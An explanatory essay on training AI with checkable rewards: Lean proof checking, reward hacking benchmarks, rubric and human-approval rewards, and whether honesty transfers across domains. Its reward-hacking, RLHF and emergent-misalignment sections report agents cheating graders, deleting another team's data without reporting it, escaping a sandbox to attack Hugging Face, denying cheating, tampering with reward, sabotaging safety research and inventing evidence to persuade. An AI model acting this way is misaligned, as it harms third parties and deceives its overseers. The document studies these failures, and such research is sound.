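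In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let it accept an invalid proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing odd ones by 3n + 1, you will eventually reach 1. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and a separate bug in the old nanoda let through what this proof put there. Within three days another researcher had reduced the file to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

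If a developer had been using that kernel to reward a model, a model that found the bug could have earned full reward for any theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities therefore ran several checkers written in different programming languages, including two formally proved never to accept a false proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, cautions that the compiler used to build a verified checker may still have bugs. One of the two verified checkers is a translation of the other into a different language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

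Some checkers were also incomplete. Older versions of the two verified checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, though a newer version of the first accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In training, any of these checkers would at first have withheld the reward for a valid proof.

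On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 794 files compiled, the statements matched, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computers could not run the check in a sandbox, which would stop malicious code in the files from tampering with the check, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

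In December 2025, the paper on Seed-Prover 1.5, a ByteDance model that writes Lean proofs, described formal proving at undergraduate level and beyond as difficult and computationally demanding, in contrast to the progress models had made with proofs in ordinary language. Checking a formal proof can also require a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

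The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and Claude did much of the work. It is unclear how far training on checkable problems made this possible. An expert guided Claude for months, Lean could expose false steps along the way, and the public saw only the attempt that passed. The proof also doesn't show how often Claude is right when nobody checks its work.

### A valid proof and a readable argument

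No finished paper yet explains *why* the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide, written with several AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but the inequality depends on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains the full proof, so only the explanation is incomplete.

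A prose proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem may not be the same proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In one, a model receives a correct formal statement and a prose proof, and must produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate the prose faithfully, step by step. A model can succeed at the first task by replacing a faulty step with a different argument without saying so. Lean's acceptance then establishes the theorem, but doesn't show that the prose proof is correct.

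Bastounis and colleagues examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how often translations fail in practice, so the specific mismatches are more useful evidence. Here a true theorem may come with a prose derivation that nobody has checked, much as small models in the experiments on school problems gave right answers with invalid derivations.

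### Errors about people

No proof kernel can check the answers to factual questions, and on these a model can come to give both more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released in April 2025 and since replaced, reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column shows the score after subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

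| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | −12 |

o3 was the most accurate of the three. With the penalty for wrong answers, o1 scores highest, as it would with any penalty above about 0.7 points. If the models declined every question not marked right or wrong, o1 declined 37% of all questions and o3 only 8%. One would expect this pattern from rewards that never favour "I don't know", but o3 also differed from o1 in other ways, and o4-mini is a smaller model that probably knew fewer facts.

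### Cheating when the grader is imperfect

In agent tasks, a model works through many steps with tools, and a program often grades the result. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for satisfying the grader without doing the intended task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

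| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

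Small differences in the cheating rate mean little. The rate is an average over the scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is far too wide to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

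All these companies use reinforcement learning with automatic graders, so that alone can't explain the gap. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Grader quality is one likely reason. As with bluffing, training tends to reinforce a shortcut when it earns more reward on average than honest work, which happens more often with a grader that often misses shortcuts. Skill matters too, since a model that can nearly always solve the task honestly gets little extra reward from a shortcut. Developers can also train against cheating directly. The tracker's rates don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

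The cheating rate also depends on what the model is told. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. Strict instructions, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

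Other agents' behavior has an even larger effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Later, on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This experiment identifies the agents' surroundings as a cause of cheating, whereas a comparison of released models does not isolate a cause. A model's cheating rate therefore describes the model in a particular setting.

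A low average can also hide rare but serious cases. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By December, OpenAI's newer models had the lowest rates on the tracker. This may reflect real progress, but 25 scenarios are too few to rule out another such episode.

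### Derivations as evidence of what a model did

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable too. Efroni plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This works well for the planted shortcuts but can't detect those that nobody thought of.

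Reading the model's derivation instead can miss some of its reasoning, because models can also reason without writing anything down. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If the trend continues, stronger models will need to write down less of their reasoning, however developers later reward the written steps.

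This weakens a derivation as a record of how the model reached its answer, but not as a certificate of that answer. If a model must write out a long calculation to get it right, the absence of a shortcut in the text is some evidence that the model didn't use one. It is much weaker evidence if the model could have found and chosen the shortcut without writing it down.

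## Domains without a cheap verifier

Lean can check a proof in hours, but no program can tell someone whether to accept a job or why the Roman Republic fell. Answers to these questions are hard to check for different reasons, and the reason determines what can replace a checker. Useful criteria are whether someone can state the claim formally, what one check costs, how long people must wait for the answer, whether a check can confirm both "yes" and "no", and whether competent judges agree. The table gives rough answers for typical problems in ten domains.

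| Domain | Formal statement? | Cost of one check | Wait for the answer | Can a check confirm both yes and no? | Do competent judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Usually | Computer time, once there is a formal proof | None | Yes, given a proof or a disproof | Almost always |
| Code | Partly, because specifications leave things out | Low for a test, high for a proof | None | Tests can confirm only failure | Usually |
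| Rule-based law, such as tax | Often, except for terms like "reasonable" | A lawyer's time | None in clear cases, years if a court must decide | Usually | In clear cases |
| Biomedical claims | Partly | From a literature search to a clinical trial | Days to decades | A trial can confirm an effect but rule out only large ones | Where there are good trials |
| Forecasting | Yes, if the question is precise | Almost nothing after the event | Days to decades | Yes | Yes, after the event |
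| History | Rarely | Hours or weeks with the sources | The answer may never come | Sources can confirm an event but seldom rule one out | On many events, less on causes |
| Causal claims about society | Partly, as statistical models | Months of research | Years, or for ever | Rarely without an experiment | Often not |
| Ethics | Only from agreed premises | Low for consistency | No date settles it | No agreed test | On some cases |
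| Personal advice | Rarely | Following one person's life | Months or years | Rarely, since nobody sees the alternative | Often not |
| A model's account of its own reasons | Partly | Many reruns, or a study of its activations | Hours to weeks | It is easier to expose a false account than to confirm a true one | No settled standard |

Every domain also has questions whose answers are easy to check, such as the date of a treaty. A domain is far more manageable when it has only one difficulty rather than several. The only difficulty with forecasts is that they are slow to check. The main difficulty with code is that tests can't confirm it is correct, which made bluffing advantageous in the experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov. Tools like VeriCoT can check some legal and biomedical inferences, and retrieval can check some facts, but neither helps much with advice.

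A model's account of its own reasons is an unusual case, because the evidence exists inside a computer. Suppose a model recommends a drug and gives the patient's age as the reason. A researcher can change the age and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, age was not necessary. But the account could still be true, since the model may have had two sufficient reasons and mentioned only one.

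### Checklists and rubrics

An answer with no single right form can still meet or miss definite requirements. *Soft-SVeRL*, by Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, turns such requirements into a reward, using a method called Soft-RLVR. Suppose a user asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and "Happy reading!" at the end. One language model turns the request into five yes-or-no questions, and another marks the response against them. The reward is the share of questions the response passes, so a response that leaves out only the authors gets 0.8.

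The model Command R7B was trained this way on about 56,000 prompts and tested on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. It scored 73.9% before this training and 88.9% after training with exact rules as the reward. The table shows its scores when a language model did the grading.

| How the judge graded responses | Judge with 20 billion parameters | Judge with 120 billion parameters |
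|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 80.8% | 85.6% |
| Against a checklist | 84.2% | 85.0% |

The best checklist result was 11.1 points above the starting score, about three quarters of the gain from exact rules. The checklist helped the smaller judge but not the larger one. Scores also depended heavily on the checklist's contents. At an earlier point in training, with the smaller judge, the model scored 75.1% with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4% with checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. When the model judged its own responses in the simplest set-up, it became too lenient, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

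This is good evidence that an imperfect judge can replace an exact one for instructions about form and content. The researchers could measure the loss from using the imperfect judge only because they had exact rules to compare it with. There are no such rules for ethics or history, where a response can also follow every instruction and still be false.

Medical and scientific questions are a harder test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one judge graded answers during training and a panel of three stronger models later reviewed its marks. Among the criteria that a weak judge had newly begun to credit on medical questions, the share rejected by all three panel models rose from 39% early in training to 65% later on. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The rejected credits often went to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

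A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without it preferred the original's. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and wordier. No criterion had a negative weight, and the gains came mostly from criteria that could be met by including something. Adding a false statement doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it.

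*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as other ways models exploit rubric rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some criteria at each training step. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

Some methods reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers, so they need no judge. If six of eight attempts repeat the same myth and the other two correct it, each repetition gets a GRPO advantage of +0.25 and each correction gets −0.75. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

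### Training on checkable and uncheckable goals together

A developer could keep the exact reward for mathematics and add learned rewards for everything else. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, took this approach with mathematics, human values such as helpfulness and honesty, and tutoring. Their model has one shared network with a separate output layer for each goal, and a user can change each goal's weight when the model answers.

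Process reward models have also been trained for goals that have no right answer. Where continuing a response from a given step takes little compute, the training uses the Math-Shepherd method, but a language model calibrated on human ratings judges the continuations because there is no known answer to check them against. The judge's errors therefore end up in the step labels.

Shen and colleagues report that performance on several goals improved together, with limited interference. Performance on checkable goals improved most when the process reward model chose among candidate steps while the model was answering. Subjective goals benefited more from the training itself. Each goal had its own training signal, so the experiment shows that one model can learn to pursue them all. To test whether training on mathematics makes a model more truthful elsewhere, researchers would have to withhold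 the other signals.

### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts can be scored without judging the reasoning behind them, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

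*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.081. It also reports results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. A bot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, and one based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places by September 2026.

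*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points. The organisation that runs ForecastBench, another forecasting test, came to a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

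These contests tracked a large change in skill without anyone checking a derivation, but they needed many questions because one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is lower (better) by only 0.01, and it takes roughly 340 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

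In training, a developer can avoid waiting for a forecast's outcome by using events that have already happened but are more recent than the model's training text, provided the answers haven't leaked into the training data. This doesn't help with claims about the next fifty years. It also can't settle whether a tax cut caused a boom or whether personal advice helped someone, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. And an accurate forecast can come from a bad argument, just as a correct total can come from an incorrect list of primes.

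### Human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes highly rated responses more probable. RLHF works in any domain where people have opinions, but it rewards responses that look right to them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

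| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. When answering questions about passages, the trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. When writing programs, it produced less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

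The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time might have done better. Wen and colleagues also based the programming reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code. The programming row therefore illustrates the risk of weak tests as much as the risk of rewarding approval. Even so, the developers did nothing to encourage deception, and the rewards were ordinary.

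More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for persuasion in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model played the juror. The reward was how much the prosecutor's three messages raised the juror's stated probability of conviction.

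A stubborn juror started each trial at a probability of 0.1, and its average final probability rose from 0.59 before training to 0.96 after 100 updates. The model went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. It also invented more in two settings it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Training also made the models worse at recognising invented claims when questioned about them, so they made some of these claims without knowing they were invented. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable persuasion, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. One weakness is that the same model served as juror and as judge of misconduct, so people might react differently.

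Users' ratings can also favour a less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had one model answer factual questions under different instructions while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user.

About 400 people then each discussed policy or revised emails with one version. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though the final emails were about equally good across versions. They rated the extra-flattering version no higher than the ordinary one. The study involved no training, and the ratings came from different tasks than the accuracy scores. But a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the model for giving in to users.

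People do better when they find out whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback reduced their reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%. Participants without feedback showed no such decline. Even without feedback, an assistant that talked with participants persuaded them more often when it argued for a true answer (81% of the time) than for a false one (48%). Human approval is therefore a weak signal of truth, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to win approval with false answers.

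### Does honesty carry over?

If these substitutes are weak, a developer might hope that good habits from mathematics spread to other subjects. A model that learns to justify each step and express uncertainty in mathematics might do so everywhere, or it might learn to recognize when its work is checked and be careful only then. Good results in mathematics fit both possibilities, so telling them apart requires tests in subjects where the model received no reward during training.

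Confidence is the most studied case. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. The reward, like RLCR's, penalized the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. If a model states confidence p and has probability q of being right, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. The researchers tested the model on hard mathematical problems (BeyondAIME) and obscure factual questions (SimpleQA). The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

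| Test | Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Before | 29.1% | 0.632 | 71.5% |
| BeyondAIME | Ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 78.6% |
| BeyondAIME | Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 90.2% |
| SimpleQA | Before | 6.2% | 0.821 | 56.1% |
| SimpleQA | Confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 70.4% |

On SimpleQA, a model could reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence on every answer, since nearly all its answers are wrong. The last column, which a uniform drop in confidence would not change, shows that some ability to tell knowledge from guesswork did carry over. But the model remained badly overconfident, and Wu and colleagues give no SimpleQA result for the ordinary reward, so part of the improvement might come from training on mathematics regardless of the reward.

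They also tried stating a confidence threshold in each prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. In preliminary runs, the threshold hardly affected how often the model declined to answer, so training with a reward that favours honesty in theory may still not make a model honest.

Other results conflict on whether calibration carries over to new domains. *CALIBER* (2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) report that calibration learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from transferring confidence estimates between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on true labels of correctness lost its advantage over other methods in a new domain. The methods differ too much for a simple conclusion,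 but transfer is clearly not automatic. All these test questions have known answers, because researchers need them to measure calibration.

Training a model to admit mistakes may generalize further. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. They tested it on long tasks with a secret instruction, such as to book flights only with one expensive airline and not reveal this. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did and made false admissions at most 1% of the time.

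They then varied the training, using questions on which the model was consistently and confidently wrong. The transfer mostly disappeared when the training admissions matched the true answer but contradicted what the model appeared to believe, and much of it returned when they matched that apparent belief instead. With checkable rewards, a checker can test whether an answer is true but not whether the model believes it. If the result holds for reinforcement learning, correcting a confident mistake may therefore make a model more accurate without making it more honest.

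Some of the trained model's admissions may reflect weaker obedience. The secret objectives came from the prompt, and when a user contradicted the model's system instructions, it obeyed them 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. The model still pursued the secret objectives as often as before.

OpenAI tested a related idea with reinforcement learning. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a confession after its answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The confessions became modestly more honest with training, including in situations unlike the training tasks. This supports training honesty directly, but it isn't evidence that rewarding correct derivations has the same effect.

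### When cheating carries over

Dishonest habits can also spread from one domain to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the spread. The spread therefore seems to depend on how training presents cheating as well as on the reward for it.

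In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, training a model in 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew a model could cheat. The model tampered with its own reward and took serious unauthorised actions in simulated security tests, which the original model never did. But it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or no harmful way to earn a high score. The researchers warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem.

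This is the best evidence that a model can learn to act differently when a grader is present. The model had practised cheating on tasks chosen for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that sound checking would have the same effect. It does count against inferring how a model will behave on ungraded tasks from how it behaves on graded ones, or the reverse.

Skill alone doesn't seem to make a model honest. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real requests from scientists, found that the share of assessments with exaggerated claims ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models. Two models whose overall scores differed by only 0.16 points had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. The comparison doesn't show which training choices caused the difference.

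### The missing experiments

No published experiment appears to test directly whether training on checked derivations makes a model more honest about history, ethics or personal advice. Such an experiment would train two copies of a model on the same mathematical problems, rewarding one for valid steps and the other only for right answers, and leave a third copy without this training. The researchers would then compare all three on other subjects, using prompts that give no sign of a grader, and check that any difference in honesty was not due only to greater knowledge.

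For history, researchers could use archives that opened after the models were trained. Ethics and advice have no answer key, but researchers can still test whether a model's answers are consistent. Naveed and Fain used pairs of stories that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides to measure how often a model told both people that they were not in the wrong. Sometimes neither person is to blame, but a model that clears whoever is asking is not basing its answer on what happened in the quarrel.

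It also seems that no one has tested whether training on valid derivations makes a model's account of its own reasons more accurate. Before and after each kind of training, researchers could change the facts that a model cites and see whether its answer changes. This would work for a moral judgement as well as for a sum, because researchers wouldn't have to agree on the right answer.
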